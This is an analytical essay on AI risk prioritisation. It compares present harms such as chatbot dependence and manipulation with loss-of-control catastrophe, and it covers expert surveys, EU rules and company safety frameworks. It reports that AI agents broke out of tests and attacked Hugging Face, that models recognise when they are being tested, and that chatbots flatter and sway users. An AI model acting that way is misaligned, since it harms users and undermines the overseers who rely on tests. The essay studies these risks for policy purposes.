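Making AI more obedient creates a similar problem. A police force of perfectly controllable machines would be very unlikely to turn on its government, which is the outcome that research on active loss of control aims for. But human officers sometimes refuse orders to break up a peaceful protest, and the machines never would. Protecting citizens as well as the government's control would require laws that limit what anyone could order the machines to do, and courts or other independent bodies with the power to enforce them.

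## Weighing a measured harm against an uncertain catastrophe

When no single measure would help with both concerns, funders and lawmakers have to decide which to put first. A common answer is that harms we can already observe should come before a catastrophe that may never happen. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists "speculative and uncertain" first among critics' objections to that year's extinction warnings.

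### The case for certain harms first

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should devote most of their time to urgent risks. It accepts that they must eventually deal with existential ones.

There are good reasons to address present harms first. A ministry that tackles a present harm can find out who is suffering and check within a year or two whether its remedy works. If it prepares for a danger that never existed, it has wasted the money. If the danger is far off, researchers will understand it better later, so waiting does little harm.

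The argument for waiting depends on how much time there is. In July 2025, Brookings thought there was plenty, because progress seemed to have slowed and AI agents were far from doing AI research as well as a human technician. About a year later, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. An unrecoverable loss of control may still be distant, but we can no longer safely assume that it is.

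Present harms are only partly certain, because nobody has a good estimate of their size. A policymaker is therefore comparing an uncertain quantity with a much more uncertain one.

### Expected harm

The usual reply is that the size of a harm matters as well as its probability. Suppose potholes cost a town's drivers $200,000 a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that would cost $50 million. The flood probably won't happen in the next 50 years. But its expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) is $500,000 a year, more than twice that of the potholes. A council that always put certain harms first would not build a flood wall until it had filled every pothole.

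Weighting each impact by its likelihood is a routine way to rank risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to do this.

The reply works only if the probability of catastrophe rests on some evidence. Otherwise, anyone could imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh every real harm, however unlikely it was. Sætra and Danaher cite a 1989 article that describes two opposite traps in thinking about existential risks: failing to notice real ones and inventing imaginary ones. The break-ins of 2026 make it hard to call loss of control imaginary, but we can't infer from them how probable an unrecoverable loss of control is.

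### A break-even example

We can instead ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for its expected harm to equal a present harm. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and 2% of them lose some control over their lives as a result. Each of these 20 million people would give up 5% of a year of good life, or about 18 days, to avoid a year of this. The annual loss is then:

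1,000,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 million years of good life

Over five years, that comes to 5 million. Now suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, who would each have lived another 40 years. It would cost 32 billion years of life. If p is the probability that it happens within the same five years, the two expected harms are equal when:

p × 32 billion = 5 million

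So p is about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,400. If the true probability is higher than that, the catastrophe has the larger expected harm. More generally:

break-even probability = (users × share affected × loss per person per year × years) / (deaths × years lost per death)

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Lower value | Break-even | Higher value | Break-even |
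|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users affected (2%) | 0.2% | 1 in 64,000 | 20% | 1 in 640 |
| Loss per affected person (5% of a year) | 0.5% | 1 in 64,000 | 25% | 1 in 1,280 |
| Deaths in the catastrophe (800 million) | 1 million | 1 in 8 | 8 billion | 1 in 64,000 |
| Years of life lost per death (40) | 20 | 1 in 3,200 | 60 | 1 in 9,600 |

Doubling any of these assumptions either doubles or halves the answer, so the ones we know least about matter most. The size of the catastrophe has by far the largest effect. If the disaster would kill a million people, the present harm is greater unless the disaster has at least a one-in-eight chance of happening. If it would cause human extinction, a chance of 1 in 64,000 is enough to outweigh the present harm. That threshold would be far lower if we also counted the people who would otherwise have been born later, though many people reject counting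 them.

The share of users affected is the next most important factor. The lower value, 0.2%, is close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. The higher value would be reasonable only if mild harm were very common.

### What the calculation leaves out

The best use of the next dollar depends on how much harm it would prevent, and we couldn't work that out from the two expected harms alone, even if we knew them exactly. The flood has the larger expected harm, but if a wall would cost $100 million and filling the potholes would cost $50,000, the council should fill the potholes.

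In the chatbot example, a programme that reduced the present harm by 1% for five years would save 50,000 years of good life. To do as much good, the same money would have to lower the probability of the catastrophe by about 1 in 640,000, and nobody can observe whether a project has achieved that. Researchers can at least test remedies for over-reliance, as Maier and colleagues did with their message to people practising fractions, but those studying loss of control have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often agents break rules in simulated tests.

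The probabilities are also poorly known, and averaging people's estimates can hide this. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.001% and the other puts it at 1%. Their average is about 0.1%, six times the break-even figure, although nine of them think the chance is far below that figure. A policymaker who uses the average lets one expert decide the ranking, while using the median ignores her estimate, which could be a terrible mistake if she is right.

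Irreversibility is another reason to act early on a large risk. If a government spends too little on chatbot dependence this year, it can spend more next year, and many of the people affected can still recover. After an unrecoverable loss of control, nobody could correct the mistake. This justifies spending something to prevent a catastrophe even if its probability seems to be below the break-even point. However, some present harms, such as deaths by suicide, are permanent too, and a child who leaves school without learning to reason through a problem may never catch up.

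The calculation also leaves out who suffers. The total is the same whether the loss falls on 20 million people who were already lonely or is spread evenly over a billion. It doesn't account for whether the people harmed had agreed to the risk or gained anything from it. Someone who depends on a chatbot has usually had some benefit from it, whereas a catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI.

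Measuring lost autonomy and deaths on one scale is perhaps the most questionable step. The example treats 20 million people each losing the equivalent of 18 days as being as bad as 25,000 deaths a year. Some people would say no number of small losses adds up to a death. Others think manipulating someone wrongs her even if she would notice no loss, in which case the number of days she would give up to avoid it doesn't measure how serious the wrong is.

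This problem is smaller if the catastrophe is also a loss of autonomy. Suppose AI permanently took control from 8 billion people, killed nobody, and left each person's life 10% worse for 40 years. The loss would also equal 32 billion years of good life. Anyone who thinks the example undervalues autonomy would then have to raise the estimates for both the near-term harm and the catastrophe, so the break-even probability would stay about the same.

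### Standard risk analysis as common ground

Sætra and Danaher argue that people on both sides should use the methods companies already use to manage risks. Their main tool is a risk matrix, a chart of likelihood against impact. They tentatively place runaway AI that causes human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and biased AI systems at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. The analyst also assesses how much control of each risk could improve, which partly addresses what extra effort would achieve.

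The dispute has been compared to a strategy meeting at a chemical company. One executive worries about spills, and another worries that the company's reliance on carbon will eventually put it out of business. Trained managers would see no need to choose, and would deal with spills now while preparing to change the business.

Taking a risk seriously doesn't always require action. A company can tolerate a risk, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else (for example, through insurance) or terminate the activity that causes it. In these terms, the 2023 letter called for laboratories to terminate an activity for six months. Someone could accept the warning about extinction and still tolerate the risk for now. Transferring the risk doesn't solve the problem for society as a whole, because the harm still falls on someone.

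Some critics reject the whole exercise of quantifying risks. They see the choice of which risks to quantify as political, because it favours some people's concerns and can make a future the critics don't want seem more legitimate. Sætra and Danaher accept that such critics are unlikely to agree on a matrix with people worried about extinction. But they think both sides would benefit from separating the size of a particular risk from the political effects of discussing it, since the two are often confused. A critic who thinks extinction gets too much weight could then say so in terms the other side can answer.

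This is good advice, and following it would have improved many of the exchanges of 2023. But a matrix is a crude tool for this comparison. A disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone could both count as "very high impact", even though their break-even probabilities differ by a factor of 8,000. The method also can't produce the missing probabilities, so people have asked experts to estimate them.

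### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The most detailed attempt is the survey that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

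For each of the 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that these made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
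|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most limited restrictions |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant restrictions on thousands of people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Near-total suppression for up to millions |
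| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Abolition of rights for millions across continents |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They rated dangerous AI capabilities highest, at 21.5%. With mitigation, their estimate for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%, while inequality and unemployment, at 11%, was one of only five risks still above 10%.

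Loss of human agency and autonomy was not among those five, and no risk fell below 5%, so the panel's figure for it with mitigation lies between 5% and 10%. The category covers people delegating key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". One expert put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with mitigation, arguing that cheap controls would do little about gradual disempowerment. Another feared that people would neglect this risk over the next five years, when they might still be able to prevent the worst outcomes.

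Over-reliance ranked much higher as a concern (eighth) than by severity (twentieth), perhaps partly because only those who claimed expertise in it, 111 at most, rated its severity. The severity scale probably contributed too, because none of its ten areas is about a person's judgement, relationships or capacity for self-rule. If 20 million people each became a little worse at running their own lives, an expert would have to translate this into deaths, money or violated rights before it could count for much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that gradual social changes may be harder to fit to the scale than security threats.

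The study also divides harms to autonomy among several categories, so the low rank of over-reliance does not mean that harms to autonomy rank low as a whole. It places targeted manipulation under fraud and job loss under inequality. The experts were also told that false information can undermine users' autonomy, and it ranked among the five most severe risks, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

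### How far to trust the ratings

The study's most serious weakness is that it counts a loss of $100 billion the same as a million deaths. This implies a value of $100,000 per life, which few people would accept. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that experts were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

One expert objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing overall. Another thought AI-assisted financial scams had already passed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. The 11% for inequality and the 9% for misalignment may therefore refer to very different events. Neither figure can be used in the break-even formula, because we don't know how many deaths, if any,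 the experts had in mind.

Having experts rate only their own fields makes sense for technical questions, but people may choose to work on a danger because it worries them. Those who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be even more worried. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, do. Some ratings also come from few people. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency.

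Combining the figures would be a mistake, and the researchers warn against reading the results this way. Eighteen independent risks, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18), but these risks overlap and probably rise and fall together. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying that the ratings show what experts think is "worth paying attention to now".

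The ratings are also partly out of date, because the last round ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the study and the attack together, but the experts did not know about the attack when they answered. Some of them had doubted that AI systems could have goals of their own, and the attack might not change their minds, since the agents were pursuing assigned tasks. But the panel would probably rate misalignment higher today, even though companies have since added safeguards.

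### Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probability of defined events and try to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, at least 60 times as high.

Much of the gap must come from the definitions. The tournament threshold was 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the number in the Delphi study, and a purely financial loss would not meet it. Saeri and colleagues say that when forecasting platforms ask a question closer to theirs, the estimates agree with their panel's to within an order of magnitude. This is loose agreement, since one figure could still be nearly ten times the other.

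The probabilities are much higher over a longer period. The same researchers cite an estimate from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Someone could consistently think a disaster on this scale is very unlikely by 2030 and still want to start preparing now, particularly if the preparations would take many years.

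Tournaments have a clearer threshold than the Delphi study, and some participants have a record of accurate forecasts. But that record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past cases. The 2023 results are also older than the Delphi ratings, so they reflect even less of what AI agents can now do.

The break-even example used the same threshold of 800 million deaths, so its result of 0.016% is roughly comparable to the tournament range, though that range covers all AI disasters, not only loss of control. The lowest estimate, 0.01%, is slightly below the break-even point, which would make the hypothetical present harm the larger of the two. The highest, 0.35%, is about 22 times the break-even point. Under the same assumptions about chatbot users, which harm ranks higher therefore depends on which forecasters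 one believes.

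## Building risk assessments on current evidence

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone has good estimates of its present harms or the chance of a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

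Suppose a legislature makes companion chatbots remind users that they aren't talking to a human. Companies add the reminders, and politicians tell voters they have dealt with the problem. If the reminders don't reduce dependence, a second law will be hard to pass. But if the legislature waits five years for long-term studies, many teenagers will have grown up with these chatbots, and the studies will describe products that no longer exist.

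The dilemma is milder for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. A law can expire after three years unless the legislature renews it, and a duty to report incidents produces useful evidence even if the risk proves small. The choice is hardest when both the measure and the harm would be difficult to undo.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show about autonomy | How it can mislead |
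|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That a harm can happen, and how | Nobody knows how many cases go unreported |
| Usage logs | How often people hand over decisions or show distress in conversations | They leave out what people do and feel offline |
| Randomised trials | Whether AI causes a change in beliefs or skills | Most are short, and an average can hide harm to a few people |
| Withdrawal trials | What regular users gain or lose by stopping | The most dependent people may refuse to take part |
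| Long-term panels | Whether changes last, and which came first | Heavy users differ from other people in many ways, and participants drop out |
| Pre-release tests | How a model behaves before the public can use it | The worst behaviour testers find may not be the worst possible |
| Expert judgement | A rough estimate where there are no data | Experts may mean different things by the same harm |

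Informal reports can give early warning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered the subject. However, the number of reports is a poor measure of risk. If a chatbot grows from 100 million users to 800 million and one user in a million complains of dependence each month, monthly complaints rise from 100 to 800 even though the risk to each user is the same. News coverage can also prompt more people to complain.

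Pre-release tests can miss even common problems. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect the excessive sycophancy of a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Models have also become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. Testers can check whether a chatbot pleads with users to stay, but dependence is particularly hard to test for before release because it develops over weeks.

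Another weakness of trials, which matters for social harms, is that they usually change one person's use of AI at a time. A woman who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks still has colleagues who ask it their questions instead of asking her. If the whole office gave it up, people might talk to each other much more, so the trial could underestimate how much ChatGPT reduces conversation. Job displacement is even harder to study with trials, because nobody can randomly assign AI to half of a national labour market.

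Evidence is more convincing when methods with different weaknesses agree. Folk and Dunn's year-long panel and Zhao's withdrawal trial both linked AI use to loneliness on at least one measure. Something other than AI use might explain the panel's result, and participants' expectations might explain the trial's, but neither would explain both. The two studies together therefore make a modest effect more believable.

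### Access to usage data

AI companies hold the records that would be most useful for studying dependence, and outsiders usually can't see them. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, for example, needed Anthropic's cooperation.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives outsiders some access, mainly to models. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access helps researchers test whether a model can deceive people, but it reveals little about how the model affects its users. The code mentions support for academic research only as one example of how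 a company might monitor its model after release.

The EU's AI Office and the code's signatories discussed in July 2026 how information about real-world use could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

To study dependence, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, with their consent, and link their chatbot use to surveys that began before they became heavy users. Because these records are very private, a company could keep the conversations on its own servers, let researchers run approved analyses there, and release only totals. But the company shouldn't be able to approve or reject analyses based on whether it expects favorable results.

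### A worked assessment of over-reliance

A hypothetical education ministry is responsible for a million secondary-school pupils and worries that chatbots are weakening their arithmetic. The ministry's figures below are invented unless they come from a named study.

The hazard is that pupils who practise with a chatbot that gives full answers will be less able to work things out for themselves. Autonomy depends on skills such as basic numeracy.

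The ministry next estimates that 300,000 pupils face the hazard, based on a survey suggesting that 60% practise mathematics with a chatbot and that half of those use one that gives full answers on request.

For the effect size, the ministry could start from the 6-point gap in unaided scores on fraction problems in Liu's second experiment. The participants were adults and the experiment lasted minutes, so applying the result to schools is a leap. The ministry assumes that the share of exposed pupils who pass a basic numeracy test also falls by 6 percentage points, and that half of this loss remains a year later. The number of extra pupils who fail is then:

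1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.06 × 0.50 = 9,000

The table shows how this estimate varies when the ministry changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Extra pupils who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who practise with a chatbot | 60% | 40% to 80% | 6,000 to 12,000 |
| Share of these whose chatbot gives full answers | 50% | 25% to 75% | 4,500 to 13,500 |
| Fall in the pass rate | 6 points | −4 to 11 points | −6,000 to 16,500 |
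| Share of the loss that lasts a year | 50% | 25% to 100% | 4,500 to 18,000 |

The range for the pass rate comes from two other trials. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, undergraduates scored about 4 points higher a week after studying with AI, while in a trial that Fan reviews, scores were 11 points lower after 45 days. So the ministry can't yet be sure that the chatbots do any harm. The table also shows that a trial measuring the effect on pupils and how long it lasts would help much more than another survey of how many pupils use chatbots.

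The ministry should choose its trigger for action before it sees new results, and the trigger should depend on what the remedy costs. Suppose schools could switch exposed pupils to a version that gives hints, for $5 each or $1.5 million in total, and that this would prevent half of the loss. If extra teaching for a pupil who fails costs $1,000, the switch pays for itself once it prevents 1,500 failures. With the other assumptions unchanged, that happens when the pass rate would otherwise fall by 2 points:

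300,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1,500

The starting estimate of 6 points is well above this trigger, so the ministry has a reasonable case for the switch now. A ban on chatbots for homework would have much greater downsides, partly because some pupils learn from chatbots, so it should have a higher trigger and require better evidence.

The ministry should also say in advance what evidence would change its mind. It could introduce the hint version in some schools first, then test pupils in all schools a year later. If the results ruled out full answers lowering the pass rate by 2 percentage points or more, it should drop the policy. With a pass rate of about 75%, this would take roughly 3,600 pupils in each group if there were no effect, and more if the ministry assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils. Most existing trials are far smaller.

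### The same steps for loss of control

An unrecoverable loss of control has never happened, so analysts can't count past cases. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe assessing it as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". But analysts can break the event into steps and look for evidence about each one.

Suppose AI agents get 1,000 opportunities a year to leave the systems they are allowed to use. In 30% of these they take a severely harmful action, which is roughly the rate for the newer models in Anthropic's simulated test. If 1% of those actions survive the first attempt to stop them, and 0.1% of the survivors become impossible to reverse, the expected number of catastrophes each year is:

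1,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.003

That is about one catastrophe every 330 years. Only the 30% comes from a test, and the last two figures are guesses. If both guesses are ten times too low, the estimate becomes about one catastrophe every three years. The calculation is useless as a forecast, but it shows that the most valuable evidence would be about whether people can stop an agent that is trying to keep running.

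Near misses provide some of this evidence. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious incident and also a near miss for something worse. The failures of isolation and detection should raise an analyst's estimates of how likely the early steps toward that worse outcome are. The successful shutdown offers only limited reassurance, because the agents were not trying to prevent it.

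Capability tests can provide further evidence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point to tests of whether agents can copy themselves, resist shutdown and improve the software they run on. They treat the results as early evidence about separate abilities, which doesn't show that current systems could combine those abilities and escape control.

A clean test result can also be less reassuring than it looks. Five of the models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs. If each run had the same independent chance of such an action, a rate of one in 15 would still produce 44 clean runs about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and even those would prove little if the models recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

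The trigger can be a level of ability. For example, a company could commit to cutting off an agent's internet access if, in even one of 20 realistic trials, the agent copies itself to outside computers and keeps running. The company would need to set this level with some margin, because testers may miss some of what a model can do.

The company could run recovery drills in which it instructs agents in a sealed network to resist shutdown while engineers try to stop them. If the engineers succeeded every time, including against more capable models, the company could lower its guesses for the last two steps, and therefore its overall estimate.

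### Harms that are hard to measure

A serious objection to this approach is that it favours harms that are easy to count. A company can count the accounts a hacker broke into, but it has no record of someone's ambitions slowly becoming less her own. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that waiting for clear evidence means systematically neglecting some risks. If officials fund only work on harms they can measure, researchers also have less reason to develop ways of measuring the rest.

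The objection that a harm is hard to measure applies to both sides of the dispute, since it is true of gradual disempowerment and of many present harms to autonomy. In some respects, active loss of control is now easier to study, because events such as unauthorised logins leave a record.

Assessors should ask the same questions about every risk, but the answers can rest on different kinds of evidence. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate how likely a meltdown is by working out which combinations of failed parts and human mistakes could cause one. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that such methods are common in aviation and cybersecurity and mattered in past debates about smoking and the ozone layer, but that people assessing AI risks rarely use them.

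Sætra and Danaher add two principles from corporate risk management. Proportionality means matching the effort to the level of risk, and alignment means considering risks together so that the responses fit each other. A small team could begin work on a poorly measured but potentially very large risk without using the whole budget.

Requiring each proposed risk to have a definite mechanism, and a possible result that would lower its estimate, excludes many of the imagined disasters that a weaker standard of evidence might otherwise let in. It may also exclude a few real dangers that nobody yet knows how to test. For those, it makes sense to fund better measurement before expensive remedies, unless the harm would be irreversible and time is short.

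### The EU code of practice

The EU's code contains many of the same steps. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. The main text dates from July 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will review it at least every two years.

Loss of control and harmful manipulation are two of the four risks that every signatory must assess. For each risk, the company has to define measurable levels based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It also has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and it may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. But each company sets its own levels, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

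The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A political influence campaign clearly fits this description, but a chatbot that flatters millions of people individually because training rewarded flattery fits less well.

Dependence and displacement are not on the code's list of four risks. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, and the code's examples include public mental health and economic security, so a company could choose to assess dependence or displacement. However, any such risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, which probably leaves out the makers of many companion apps.

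Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have five days after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These reports could reveal some of the worst cases of chatbot dependence. They are of little use for tracking a gradual loss of skill, because it doesn't happen on a particular day.

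### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins of summer 2026 are the first big test of these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Since August it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales for breaking the Act's rules on advanced models.

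It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers dispute this reading of the Act.

The answer affects other companies too. If the exemption covers internal testing, regulators will have the least power at the stage that has so far produced the clearest warnings about loss of control. Yet under the code, companies are supposed to assess risks throughout development, including before release.

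### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright, whichever model a company uses. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains its conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
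2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The company need not have intended any of this, but the ban may not apply if the effect was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

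In the case of the woman who resigned after a chatbot told her that her manager was persecuting her, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's flattery was a manipulative technique, that she would otherwise have stayed, and that losing the job did her significant harm. The first two would be very difficult to prove from one conversation. Experiments could help by showing that a design changes people's decisions on average, but a regulator might still struggle to show that it changed hers.

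A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, though the general ban on manipulation can protect a lonely person. Neither ban covers dependence that develops without manipulation, however severe it becomes.

### Persuasion in company frameworks

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of the main dangers in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Version 2 (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Some abilities relevant to loss of control, such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, became research categories, for which OpenAI is still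 developing tests.

Fortune (2025) reports that some experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to replication in OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, while others had concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to the removal of the persuasion category, which had been a strength of the first version and was missing from similar frameworks at other companies.

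The objection seems right about the main point. Rules against political campaigning restrict what customers do with a model, but they don't limit how persuasive a model may become before OpenAI adds safeguards or delays its release. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the eight-week experiment makes covert political persuasion look less urgent than other dangers, but it did not test personal decisions.

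These rules may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit Californian law and the EU code. In August, after the break-ins, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

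In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The same update addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Because the manipulation threshold concerns deliberate, large-scale misuse, it would probably not cover a chatbot whose ordinary flattery slightly distorts many people's judgement.

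### Companion-chatbot laws and missing thresholds

Some American states regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during continuing use. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break.

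The suicide procedures address a grave and recognisable harm, so there is a good case for them even without long-term studies. The evidence for the reminders is weaker. In Cheng's experiment on imaginary conflicts, telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence, and most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software. Suggesting a break might work better, and companies could easily test this by randomly varying the interval between reminders.

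A three-hour limit restricts time spent, which is a poor measure of dependence. Someone may spend an evening writing a story with a chatbot and forget about it the next day, while another person spends 20 minutes a day asking it how she should feel.

| Law or framework | Manipulation | Loss of control | Threshold for dependence | Threshold for displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies must set risk levels | Companies must set risk levels | None | None |
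| EU ban on manipulation | Banned if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Not covered | None | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Handled elsewhere | Partly covered | None | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Has a capability threshold | Covered | None | None |
| New York and California companion laws | Not their main subject | Not covered | Time reminders only | None |

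None of these sets a level of dependence or displacement at which a company or government must act. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, but such tests check how a model responds in conversation and don't set a limit on how many people may come to depend on it.

A model developer's framework reasonably has no threshold for displacement, because job losses depend on thousands of employers. A government could set one instead, for example by automatically expanding wage support when the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations passes a certain size. The rule could apply whether or not AI caused the gap, so the government would not have to settle that dispute before helping people.

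A threshold for dependence could be based on the share of regular users who say they have tried and failed to cut down. A regulator would first need to know the normal rate for other products, such as games and social media. It would also have to survey users itself so that companies could not choose the sample.

### What large companies disclose

Companies that use AI also affect people's autonomy, for instance when they decide which jobs to automate. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks.

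| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |

Few companies acknowledged harms to autonomy, and about as few acknowledged misalignment. Across all 24 risks, the number of companies that acknowledged a risk had no clear relationship to how severe experts thought it was. Even among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in this group, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment.

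This doesn't show that the companies ignore these risks. A firm may manage a risk without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. The sample also left out several leading AI developers that were not publicly traded, and the researchers gathered most of the documents early in 2026, before the summer's break-ins.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks and say which measures address each one. They point to climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. A similar effect is possible for AI but would probably be harder to achieve, because researchers haven't yet agreed on a unit for over-reliance or lost agency, as they have for emissions with tonnes of carbon dioxide.
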